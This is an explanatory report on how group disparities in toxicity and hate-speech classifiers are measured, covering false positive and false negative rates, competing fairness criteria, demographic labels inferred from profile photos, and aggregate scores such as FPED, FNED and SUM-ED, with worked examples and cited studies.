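# Measuring group disparities in toxicity and hate-speech classifiers, and combining them into one unfairness score

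## What is a fairness gap in a hate-speech classifier?

A fairness gap in a hate-speech classifier is a difference in how it handles posts by or about different groups of people. For example, the classifier may flag harmless posts by women more often than harmless posts by men, or miss more of the attacks on one ethnic group than on another. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group.

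An attribute is a characteristic that divides people, such as gender, age, country or ethnicity. Each value of an attribute defines a group, such as women or users outside the United States. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) describes group fairness as parity of some statistic across groups. A gap is a departure from that parity, so its size and even its direction depend on the statistic chosen.

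*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. A foul-mouthed complaint about a football referee may therefore be toxic without being hateful. Classifiers often confuse the two. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), on average 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but not hateful. Fairness gaps are calculated the same way for both kinds of classifier, so "hateful" here means whatever the classifier should catch, and "harmless" means everything else.

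### From text to flag

A classifier takes a text, usually a single post without the conversation around it, and outputs a score, most often between 0 and 1. A higher score marks the text as more likely to be toxic or hateful. The platform or researcher picks a threshold, and the system flags every post that scores above it. A platform may then delete a flagged post, hold it for a human reviewer, attach a warning or stop recommending it.

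Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, became the standard tool of toxicity research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows that its scores do not correspond to how common the toxicity is, how severe it is or how much annotators agree about it, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the post is toxic. Researchers nonetheless turned the scores into yes-or-no labels, using thresholds that they chose study by study and often did not report. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

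The classifier may be a small language model, such as the open Detoxify models, fine-tuned (trained further) on posts that people have labeled. It may be a commercial moderation service, such as Amazon's or OpenAI's, that receives posts from a website and returns scores by category. Or it may be a large language model (LLM) with the platform's written rules in its prompt. When the rules change, a fine-tuned model may need new labels and retraining, while an LLM may need only a new prompt. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two newer systems, Jev and Laya, that accept a written policy like an LLM but return a probability like a conventional classifier. Platforms also combine types. In the pipelines surveyed in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), small, fast models handle most posts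 and LLMs handle the ambiguous ones.

Such systems do a growing share of moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the company aimed to pass 90% for some content formats by the end of the year. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees that the AI removes posts it should not. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Both could be true, and the average does not show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect.

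### Two kinds of mistake

To count mistakes, researchers need a test set of posts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless. They then compare the flags with the labels and compute three rates:

- **False positive rate (FPR)**: harmless posts that the classifier flags, divided by all harmless posts.
- **False negative rate (FNR)**: hateful posts that the classifier misses, divided by all hateful posts.
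- **True positive rate (TPR)**: hateful posts that the classifier flags, divided by all hateful posts. It equals 1 − FNR.

The denominator of the false positive rate (FPR) includes only non-hateful posts, so a group does not get a higher FPR merely because its members write more hate.

The two mistakes also harm different people, since a false positive silences an author who did nothing wrong and a false negative leaves the target of an attack unprotected. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found both mistakes. The services tended to flag slurs that a group's members have reclaimed and replies that argue against hate, and they missed hate that was insinuated without slurs.

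Moving the threshold trades one type of error for the other. Suppose three hateful posts have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless posts have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags one harmless post and misses one hateful post, so FPR and FNR are both 1/3. A threshold of 0.8 lowers the FPR to 0 but raises the FNR to 2/3. No threshold classifies all six posts correctly, because one harmless post scores higher than two of the hateful ones.

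That last fact depends on the scores themselves, not the threshold, and AUC measures it. AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. The six posts form nine hateful–harmless pairs, and the hateful post scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of post perfectly. An LLM that answers only "hateful" or "not hateful" has an FPR and an FNR, but it gives no graded score from which to compute an informative AUC.

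Ranking comments well and setting a sensible threshold are separate tasks, as the audit's figures for Civil Comments illustrate. The auditors sampled equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from this collection of online comments.

| Service (queried in 2024) | FPR | FNR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 0.974 |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.972 |
| Google Natural Language API | 58.4% | 1.8% | 0.674 |

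Amazon's service and Perspective rank the comments about equally well, but Perspective misses more than twice as many toxic ones. Much of that difference probably comes from where the threshold is set. Google's service misses almost no toxic comments but flags more than half of the harmless ones. Because its AUC is low, a better threshold could fix only part of the problem.

### A worked example: women and men

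Now split the posts by group. The following figures are invented. They describe a classifier's flags on 1,000 posts, 500 by women and 500 by men. (Gender here belongs to the author. One could equally sort posts by the gender of the people they are about.)

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| … of which flagged | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Hateful posts | 100 | 200 | 300 |
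| … of which flagged | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| FPR | .10 | .05 | .079 |
| FNR | .20 | .30 | .267 |
| TPR | .80 | .70 | .733 |
| Flag rate (flagged posts ÷ all posts) | 24% | 31% | 27.5% |

The classifier is twice as likely to flag a harmless post by a woman as a harmless post by a man. It is also more likely to flag a hateful post if a woman wrote it. Overall, though, it flags a larger share of men's posts.

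There is no trick in this. In the example 40% of the men's posts are hateful and only 20% of the women's. This share is the group's base rate, and the flag rate depends on it, by a formula that Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) use in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The flag rate is .20 × .80 + .80 × .10 = .24 for women and .40 × .70 + .60 × .05 = .31 for men. The rate is higher for men because their higher base rate outweighs the classifier's lower true and false positive rates for them.

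### Three ideas of group fairness

**Demographic parity** requires equal flag rates across groups. The example classifier's flag rate is 7 percentage points higher for men than for women, so by this standard it burdens men. Demographic parity is practical to check because anyone can compute a flag rate without knowing which posts are truly hateful. But *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) identifies two serious flaws. First, a classifier could flag men's hateful posts accurately, flag women's posts at random, and still pass if the overall rates match. Second, a classifier that makes no mistakes can fail. In the example, it would flag 20% of the women's posts and 40% of the men's, a gap of 20 points compared with 7 for the flawed classifier in the table.

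**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates. Here they are .80 for women and .70 for men, so the classifier fails this test too, this time by treating women more strictly.

The name "equal opportunity" can mislead in this setting. Hardt and colleagues were thinking of decisions such as loans, where the "positive" outcome is one that people want, and they argued that people who would repay should have an equal chance of a loan whatever their group. In moderation, the positive outcome is a flag, which no author wants. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* warns that labelling the unwanted outcome as positive inverts the meaning of the two errors and often causes confusion. For an author, the closest equivalent to getting the loan is having a harmless post left alone. That happens to 90% of women's harmless posts and 95% of men's, and equalizing those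 rates means equalizing the FPR. Equal true positive rates mean that the classifier catches the same share of hate from each group. A claim that a hate-speech classifier satisfies equal opportunity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome counts as positive.

**Equalized odds** requires both the FPR and the TPR (equivalently, the FPR and the FNR) to be equal across groups. The example classifier fails both requirements, with gaps of .05 in the FPR and .10 in the FNR. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates.

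So men are the disadvantaged authors under demographic parity, while women are under both error rates. The platform can't satisfy everyone by adjusting the thresholds, either. If it raises the threshold for men until it flags 24% of their posts, as it does for women, it has to drop 35 of its 155 flags on men's posts. At most 15 of those flags were mistakes, so the platform now misses at least 20 hateful posts that it used to catch. The men's FNR rises from .30 to at least .40, which at least doubles the FNR gap between men and women.

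Satisfying equalized odds instead widens the gap in flag rates from 7 points to 15. If both groups have an FPR of .05 and a TPR of .80, equalized odds holds exactly, but the flag rates become 20% for women and 35% for men.

Bargh and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. When two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's flag rate from the other's leaves

difference in flag rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

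In the case just described, the product is .20 × .75 = .15. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. A classifier with TPR equal to FPR flags harmless posts at the same rate as hateful ones, so its flags don't help identify hateful posts. A classifier that flags nothing is one example, and it passes all three tests.

Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. If the bank selects 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who wouldn't in each group, every criterion holds, but the selection is no better than random. If it raises the TPR to .70 in both groups and leaves the FPR at .30, it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. It can bring both selection rates back to 30% while keeping the TPR at .70, but then the FPR is .10 for experienced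 workers and .26 for young ones.

Someone therefore has to choose between flag rates and error rates. For moderation, the case for error rates seems stronger to me, because a flag rate counts posts flagged by mistake together with hateful posts flagged correctly.

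## Whose gender, age, country or ethnicity is measured?

The invented example of women's and men's posts used the gender of the authors. Other studies of "gender bias" sort posts by a different person's gender, and their results answer a different question. Four people can supply the attribute:

- **The author** wrote the post and is the person whom a false positive silences.
- **The target** is the person or group that the post is about, whom a false negative leaves unprotected.
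- **The annotator** read the post for the test set and labelled it hateful or harmless. A gap between annotator groups means that the classifier agrees with some people's judgement more than with others'.
- **The user** is the person a language model is working for. A chatbot with a memory feature may add this person's country or age to its prompt, and its verdict on the same post may change as a result.

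Suppose a young woman in Nigeria posts a joke about old men. An annotator in Ohio labels it harmless, but a chatbot working for a user in Britain flags it. This false positive raises the FPR for women if the researcher groups posts by the author's gender, or for men if by the target's. If the researcher groups posts by country, it counts toward the FPR for Nigeria, the United States or Britain, depending on whether the researcher uses the author's country, the annotator's or the user's.

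### Authors and targets

A post's text often names its target, so researchers can sort posts by target without knowing anything about the account that posted them. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), mentioning certain groups, such as women and disabled people, lowered a model's hate scores, and the model also missed much more of the hate against those groups.

The text is a less reliable guide to who wrote it. Some studies use dialect as a stand-in for ethnicity, but an author's dialect does not always indicate their ethnicity. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that reducing a classifier's bias against a dialect did not reduce its tendency to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

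In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured gaps between author groups and between target groups. They compared false positives across author groups, because wrongly flagging a post harms its author, and false negatives across target groups, because missing a hateful post harms its target. Their author data were 83,077 English tweets with each author's gender and ethnicity (white or non-white). Their target data were 44,671 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, whose annotators recorded which group a post offends.

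The study's main subject was word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Embeddings absorb stereotypes from the text they come from, so that "nurse" may sit closer to "she" than to "he". Hard debiasing deletes the gendered or ethnic component from neutral words, and soft debiasing only shrinks it. Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on three well-known sets of embeddings, in their original and debiased forms. They then used logistic regression to compare each group's errors with those of a reference group, which was men for gender and white people for ethnicity. These are the coefficients before debiasing:

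| Embeddings | False positives: women authors | False positives: non-white authors | False negatives: women targets | False negatives: Black targets | False negatives: Asian targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipgrams | −.02 | −.14 | −.42 | −.84 | −.09 |
| FastText | −.07 | −.03 | .26 | −.83 | .42 |
| GloVe | .05 | −.09 | .54 | −.43 | −.79 |

A positive coefficient means more mistakes than for the reference group. A coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of a mistake by *e* to the power *b*, so GloVe's .54 means that the odds of missing an attack on women were about 1.7 times the odds of missing an attack on men.

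The author columns do not show the expected harm. Five of the six coefficients are negative, and the exception (GloVe's .05 for women) is not statistically significant. The significant author result is for the other error, missed hate. All three classifiers missed a smaller share of the hate written by non-white authors than by white authors, with coefficients of −.20 to −.28 (p < .001). They were therefore stricter on hate written by non-white authors, but not on those authors' other writing.

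The results for the targets of attacks vary more. Two of the three classifiers missed attacks on women more often than attacks on men. The study also reports that the classifiers missed significantly more attacks on Asian people than on Black people (p < .001), although the GloVe coefficients indicate the opposite.

Debiasing did not clearly help either group of people. Its only significant effects on target gaps were harmful. With Skipgrams, the coefficient for attacks on women rose by .68 after hard debiasing (p = .041) and by .70 after soft debiasing (p = .042). The odds of missing an attack on women went from about a third lower than for men to about 30% higher, though the gap after debiasing was not itself significant. I would give these two p-values little weight, since the study tested 18 such changes and chance alone would produce about one below .05. For authors, soft debiasing of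 FastText raised false positives for women by .25, but this was not quite significant (p = .07).

Sun and colleagues conclude that author bias and target bias respond differently to debiasing. They may be right, but the two datasets also differ in what they count as a positive post (hate in one, offensiveness in the other) and in the size of each group. Only 660 posts in the target data were about white people, the reference group for ethnicity, so a random 15% test set would contain about 100 of them.

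### Annotators

An annotator did not write the post and may not belong to the group it attacks, so a gap between annotator groups is a difference in agreement rather than in false positives or false negatives. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 484 volunteers to judge 300 posts from the hate-speech dataset Dynahate and to report their own gender, age, ethnicity, country and education. They averaged each group's judgements of each post and correlated the averages with the dataset's original labels and with several classifiers' outputs.

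The original labels correlated at .69 with the judgements of white volunteers and at .56 with those of Black volunteers. Perspective API's scores correlated at only .29 with the judgements of white volunteers, the lowest of any ethnic group, and at .32 with those of Black volunteers. So a classifier's scores can best match one group's judgements while the labels used to test it best match another's. Annotators also affect every error rate in this report, because their labels determine which flags count as mistakes.

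Here the researchers could simply ask people for their attributes. Authors of old tweets are much harder to ask.

### The user in the prompt

A language model's classifications can also depend on the information it has about its user. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) studied whether having the user's country in a chatbot's memory changes how it classifies posts. They gave 4,826 English posts to five open models that were small by current standards (3.8 to 27 billion parameters), first with no country and then with an instruction to "adopt the identity of someone from" a given country. The countries included twelve that rank low on indexes of human, women's or LGBTQ+ rights, such as Afghanistan, Cuba, Nigeria and Russia.

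| Model | FNR, no country | FNR, with country | Macro-F1, no country | Macro-F1, with country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.4% | 71.4% | .743 | .627 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0% | 30.7% | .806 | .751 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.1% | 75.1% | .608 | .561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 42.4% | 31.8% | .741 | .554 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.7% | 6.1% | .664 | .596 |

Macro-F1, an overall performance score that gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight, fell for all five models when the prompt included a country. Llama, Nemo and Gemma missed more hateful posts. DeepSeek and Phi missed fewer, so their scores must have fallen because they flagged more harmless posts.

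When the researchers translated the posts into each country's official language but left the country out of the prompt, Llama's false negative rate stayed at 32.2%, so language was not the cause.

The countries are harder to compare. With Nigeria in the prompt, Llama missed 62.1% of the hateful posts, almost twice its usual rate on nearly the same posts. With North Korea it missed 91.7%, but the researchers discarded invalid answers such as refusals, and the published counts imply that only 564 of about 1,316 hateful posts remained. The counts also imply just 50 hateful posts for Britain and 927 for the United States, apparently because the researchers used each of these countries only with posts written by people from that country. The British and American rates may therefore differ from the others because of the posts as well as the prompt. In the study's text, the researchers also describe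 Llama's miss rates for Britain and the United States as lower than its rate with no country, but in their table both are higher, at 54.0% and 59.8%.

It is also unclear whether the changed answers are errors. The prompt told the model to answer in strict accordance with the identity of someone from a given country, rather than only mentioning where the user lives, so a model that predicted what such a person would call hateful was following instructions. Piot and colleagues count any departure from the original label as a mistake, whichever country is in the prompt.

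*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead compared models with people from different regions, and found that geographic cues in the prompt improved agreement with people from the region. Giving the models personal attributes to imitate made their labels more variable. Whether mentioning a user's country makes a verdict better or worse can therefore depend on whose judgement the researcher treats as correct. If a platform wants one rule for everyone, a verdict that changes with the reader is a fault. Piot and colleagues reduced this fault by training Llama with a penalty for answers that became wrong when a country appeared in the prompt. Its false-negative rate for Afghanistan fell from 66.7% to 33.1%, but the rate for Russia, which was not among the four countries used in this training, remained at 68.3%.

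### How the Multilingual Twitter Corpus got its groups

The author data in the embedding study come from the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, which Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) describe in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. The corpus covers all four attributes, which describe the person who wrote the tweet. Software inferred them from Twitter profiles, and none of the users reported them for this purpose.

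Huang and colleagues requested 16 published datasets of hateful and harmless tweets and obtained seven, in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They reduced the datasets' different labelling schemes to two categories, hate speech and normal, and collected the authors' profiles. Then they assigned the attributes:

1. **Age, gender and ethnicity.** Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, estimated all three from the profile photo. If a photo showed several faces, the researchers took the first result. They dropped users who appeared to be under 13.
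2. **Country.** The researchers took coordinates or a recognisable place name from the profile and looked them up with Google Maps.
3. **Two groups per attribute.** They divided users into female and male, white and non-white, at or below the median age and above it, and inside or outside one main country for each language.

The researchers assigned groups from profile photos and deliberately ignored the tweets, which avoids a circularity. If software decides from a tweet's wording that its author is Black, and a classifier then flags the tweet for the same wording, the resulting gap between groups may reflect the wording rather than the author.

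| Language | Users | Tweets | Hateful | Median age | Main country (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 37.0% | 29 | United States (60%) |
| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 19.5% | 43 | Italy (78%) |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 8.9% | 38 | Poland (80%) |
| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 20.5% | 26 | Brazil (44%) |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 39.7% | 27 | Spain (34%) |

The age cutoff varies by language, so a 35-year-old is in the older group in English but the younger group in Italian. "Non-white" combines people whom Face++ classed as Asian, Black or Latino, so low FPRs for some of these groups can mask a high FPR for another. Only 86 people wrote the nearly 11,000 Polish tweets, an average of about 127 each, so a gap between groups in Polish may reflect the habits of a few prolific accounts.

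To check the labels, Huang and colleagues drew 50 users per language at random and had three crowdworkers classify each photo into the same two groups. Face++'s labels matched the crowdworkers' majority label for 82.8% of users on age, 88.4% on ethnicity and 94.4% on gender. Agreement varied by language; on ethnicity, it ranged from 78% in Portuguese to 96% in Italian and Polish. The check did not cover country.

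These percentages measure agreement between software and people who looked at the same photo, though they are usually called accuracy. If a woman uses a picture of her son, Face++ and the crowdworkers can agree and both be wrong about her. The crowdworkers agreed with each other only 80% of the time on age and ethnicity. High accuracy can also be misleading when one group is tiny. Face++ classed 98% of the Italian users as white. If that share is right, a program that called everyone white would be 98% accurate but couldn't be used to compare groups.

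Huang and colleagues defend inferred attributes by arguing that true ones are hard to obtain. They add that if a classifier treats two groups of users very differently, it is biased along that division even if the groups do not perfectly match their names. This seems right, since a large gap between inferred "women" and "men" shows that the classifier treats two sets of real accounts differently. But a small gap between the inferred groups doesn't show that the classifier treats women and men alike, because the gap between the real groups may be larger.

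They also acknowledge several limits. Face++ may make more errors for some groups than for others, a concern also raised by *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field. The two gender categories leave out non-binary people, and the ethnic categories hide smaller minorities. The hate labels may also be biased.

Asking authors directly would solve some of these problems, but not everyone answers. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) compares two estimates of how many of an online platform's US members hold senior jobs, by ethnicity. One used estimated ethnicity for a sample of all members, and the other used only members who had answered a survey. Both estimates were higher for white members than for Black members, but the percentages differed because the survey respondents were not typical of all members.

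### What random labelling errors do

Suppose that half of the harmless posts come from women and half from men, and that the software gets the gender right for a share *a* of each. Suppose also that, within each gender, its errors have nothing to do with whether the classifier flags the post. The posts it labels as women's are then a mixture, in which *a* of them really are by women and 1 − *a* are by men. The same happens in reverse for men:

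observed FPR for women = *a* × FPR of women + (1 − *a*) × FPR of men

observed FPR for men = *a* × FPR of men + (1 − *a*) × FPR of women

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

If the labels are perfect, *a* is 1 and the observed gap is correct. If the software guesses at random, *a* is .5 and the gap vanishes, however unfair the classifier is. Putting in the corpus's overall accuracy figures, and treating them as if they measured agreement with the truth, gives the following:

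| Attribute | Accuracy | Multiplier | A true gap of .10 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 82.8% | .656 | .066 |
| Ethnicity | 88.4% | .768 | .077 |
| Gender | 94.4% | .888 | .089 |

For example, if the true FPRs are .15 for older authors and .05 for younger ones, the observed rates are about .133 and .067. The same applies to FNR, with hateful posts in place of harmless ones.

Three equal gaps therefore look unequal, and the age gap looks smallest because Face++ is worst at judging age. This can change which of two classifiers looks fairer. Suppose one has a true gap of .10 for age and none for gender, and another has a true gap of .08 for gender and none for age. The first has the larger total gap, but measured with these labels, its gap appears to be .066 and the second's .071.

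The accuracy figures are estimates from 250 users. For age, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a true gap of .10 could appear as anything from roughly .056 to .075.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version that also covers groups of unequal size. Let α be the share of posts labelled as group A's that really belong to group B, and β the share labelled as B's that belong to A. The observed gap is then (1 − α − β) times the true one. When the groups are equal in size and the errors are symmetric, α and β both equal 1 − *a*, and the multiplier is 2*a* − 1 again.

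The shrinkage can be severe when the minority is small. If 2% of authors are non-white and the software mislabels 4% of each group, most of the people it labels non-white are white, because 4% of the white authors outnumber 96% of the non-white authors. α is then about .67 and β is close to zero, so a true gap of .10 appears as .033 even though 96% of the labels are correct. Huang and colleagues left ethnicity and country out of their Italian and Polish fairness results because those groups were so unequal in size.

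If the errors are random in this sense, a researcher who knows α and β can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by the multiplier.

### When the errors are related to the flags

Errors in demographic labels may instead be more common among the posts that a classifier flags. Suppose a face-analysis tool often mistakes Black women for men, and a hate-speech classifier often flags harmless posts by Black women. Some of the women's false positives are then counted as men's, which makes the classifier look fairer to women than it is.

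A few wrong gender labels can hide most of a gap in false positive rates (FPRs). If a classifier flags 50 of 500 harmless posts by women and 25 of 500 by men, the true FPRs are .10 and .05. If the gender-inference tool then labels 13 of the women's flagged posts as men's and makes no other mistake, the observed rates are 37/487 (.076) and 38/513 (.074). The gap almost disappears even though 98.7% of the gender labels are correct.

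Errors can also create a gap. Suppose the classifier flags 50 of 500 harmless posts by each gender, so the true gap is zero. If the tool mislabels 20 of the men's flagged posts as women's, the observed FPR becomes 70/520, or .135, for women and 30/480, or .063, for men. Under the random-error formula, labels that are 98% accurate would shrink a gap slightly at most, and could never create one.

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive how far such errors move a group's rate. Applied to the FPR in large samples, their result is

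error in the group's FPR = [F × (1 − G) × ε − G × (1 − F) × ε′] ÷ *s*

F is the overall FPR, G is the group's observed FPR, and *s* is the group's true share of harmless posts. ε is the amount by which the labels overstate the group's share of the false positives, and ε′ is the same overstatement for harmless posts that the classifier correctly does not flag. In the example of the invented gap, the labels attribute 70 of the 100 false positives to women instead of 50, so ε is .20, and ε′ is zero. With F = .10, G = .135 and *s* = .5, the formula gives an error of about .035, which matches the rise in the women's rate from .10 to .135.

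ε and ε′ depend on the authors' true groups, which the researcher doesn't know. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of error rates. They applied this to an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis, and estimated patients' ethnicity from their names and addresses. When they assumed that the labelling errors were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes, some differences in FPR between ethnic groups remained visible even with poor labels. When they assumed the strongest possible relation and a 20% error in the groups' estimated shares, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

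Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared self-reported ethnicity with ethnicity inferred from names and addresses for voters in North Carolina, using car-insurance prices as the outcome. The inference errors varied with the neighbourhood's ethnic composition and economic conditions, and they remained correlated with prices after statistical controls. The inferred labels could therefore make price gaps look smaller or larger than they did with self-reported ethnicity.

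For the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, the check on 50 users per language shows what share of the labels are wrong, but not whether wrong labels are more common among flagged posts. Dividing an age gap by .656 would therefore correct it only if the errors were random. Huang and colleagues offered to share Face++'s probabilities as well as its final labels. A researcher could use the probabilities to weight each post by how likely its author is to belong to a group, as Wastvedt and colleagues do, but would still have to assume values for ε and ε′.

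## How is the gap for one attribute calculated?

Once every test post has a group label, a researcher can compute each group's error rate. With two groups, subtracting one rate from the other gives the gap. With five ethnic groups there are ten possible subtractions, and researchers reduce them to one number in several ways. A standard choice in toxicity research is the equality difference, which adds up each group's distance from the overall rate:

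FPED = Σ |FPR of the group − overall FPR|

FNED = Σ |FNR of the group − overall FNR|

The sum (Σ) runs over all groups of the attribute, and the vertical bars turn negative differences into positive ones. FPED stands for false positive equality difference, and FNED is the equivalent for false negatives. Both are zero if all groups have the same rates. Adding the two gives SUM-ED.

### From identity words to authors

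The two sums come from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The researchers worked at Jigsaw, where early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, taken from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifiers learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

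Dixon and colleagues grouped test sentences by the identity term they contained, such as "gay" or "Muslim", because they did not know who had written the comments. They put about 50 of these terms into the same templates, some harmless ("I am…") and some toxic ("I hate all…"), which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, a difference between two terms' error rates can only come from the terms.

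They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. FPED fell from 74.13 to 52.94 and FNED from 36.73 to 30.73. When they added the same number of random passages instead, FPED was 77.72, slightly above the original. The researchers trained each model ten times, and these totals evidently add up all ten runs. A single run could not produce an FPED of 74.13, because there were only about 50 terms and one term's distance from the overall rate cannot exceed 1. Per term and run, the average distance in false positive rates fell from about .15 to about .11.

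Huang and colleagues later applied the same formula to the people who wrote the tweets in their corpus. The formula is also used outside hate speech. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) add FPED and FNED to get a single bias score for language models answering questions that tend to draw stereotyped answers.

### With two groups

For the earlier example of women's and men's posts, the two sums are

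FPED = |.10 − .079| + |.05 − .079| = .021 + .029 = .05

FNED = |.20 − .267| + |.30 − .267| = .067 + .033 = .10

and SUM-ED is .15. FPED and FNED turn out to be the plain differences between the women's and men's rates.

This always happens with two groups. Call the higher rate A and the lower rate B, and let *w* be the share of harmless posts that belong to the group with rate A. The overall rate is then *w*A + (1 − *w*)B, and the two distances from it are

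A − overall rate = (1 − *w*)(A − B)

overall rate − B = *w*(A − B)

The two distances add up to A − B, and *w* cancels out. The overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, so the groups' sizes affect where it lies but not the total of the two distances. The proof for FNED is the same, with hateful posts in place of harmless ones.

The proof requires every post to belong to one of the two groups. Suppose the test set also contains posts by authors of unknown gender, and the classifier flags these so often that the overall FPR rises to .12. FPED for women and men is then .02 + .07 = .09, although neither group's FPR has changed. A researcher can avoid this by computing the overall rate only from posts by authors whose gender is known.

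Huang and colleagues used two groups for every attribute, so each equality difference can be read as the gap between the two groups' error rates. For age in English, their recurrent neural network had an FPED of .118, meaning it wrongly flagged harmless tweets from one age group 11.8 percentage points more often than those from the other. FPED does not show which group was flagged more often.

SUM-ED discards more. These are the gender gaps of three of their classifiers in Italian:

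| Classifier | FNED | FPED | SUM-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .145 | .020 | .165 |
| Convolutional neural network | .064 | .094 | .158 |
| Recurrent neural network | .088 | .075 | .163 |

The three totals are almost equal. But the logistic regression's gap is nearly all in false negatives, meaning that it misses more hateful posts by one gender than by the other. The convolutional network's gap is larger in false positives, so it wrongly flags more harmless posts by one gender.

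SUM-ED also doesn't show whether the same group has the higher rate of both errors. In the example, both gaps come from treating women's posts more strictly. If the two FNRs were swapped, women would have higher rates of both errors and the classifier would be worse at judging their posts, but SUM-ED would still be .15.

SUM-ED weights FPR and FNR gaps equally, even though hate is usually rare. Suppose women and men each write 10,000 posts, and 1% of each group's posts are hateful. An FPR gap of .05 then means one gender has 495 more harmless posts flagged, while an FNR gap of .10 means the classifier misses 10 more hateful posts from one gender.

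Published totals can contain addition errors, so they are worth checking. For gender in Spanish, Huang and colleagues report an FNED of .131, an FPED of .061 and a SUM-ED of .292 for the logistic regression, but .131 and .061 add up to .192. A low total also doesn't mean that a classifier is good. As *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) points out, a model that gives every post the same answer has an FPED and FNED of zero.

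### With more than two groups

Suppose an attribute has four groups with equally many harmless posts, and their FPRs are .10, .10, .10 and .20. The overall FPR is .125. Three groups differ from it by .025 and one by .075, so FPED, the sum of these differences, is .15. This is more than the largest difference between any two groups, .10.

In general, if R is the largest difference between any two groups, the distances of the highest and lowest groups from the overall rate add up to R, as before. Each remaining group adds between zero and R. With *k* groups that cover all posts, FPED therefore lies between R and (*k* − 1) × R. These limits are equal for two groups, but with four groups and an R of .10, FPED could be anything from .10 to .30.

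The groups' sizes now matter. If the group with the rate of .20 has only 10% of the harmless posts, the overall FPR is .11 and FPED is .12. If it has 70%, the overall FPR is .17 and FPED is .24. Each group's FPR is the same in both cases, but FPED doubles because the mix of groups in the test set is different.

Splitting a group also raises the score. If a researcher divides the group with an FPR of .20 into two halves, say people aged 18 to 24 and 25 to 30, and both halves have that same rate, FPED rises from .15 to .225. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should not depend on the number of groups, because otherwise the results for different attributes are not comparable. Some researchers therefore divide FPED by the number of groups.

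Merging groups, by contrast, usually shrinks the gap. If the researcher compares the first group with the other three combined, the rates are .10 and .133, and the gap falls to .033. Combining the groups into two pairs gives rates of .10 and .15, and a gap of .05. The researcher gets the full gap of .10 only by comparing the fourth group with the other three combined.

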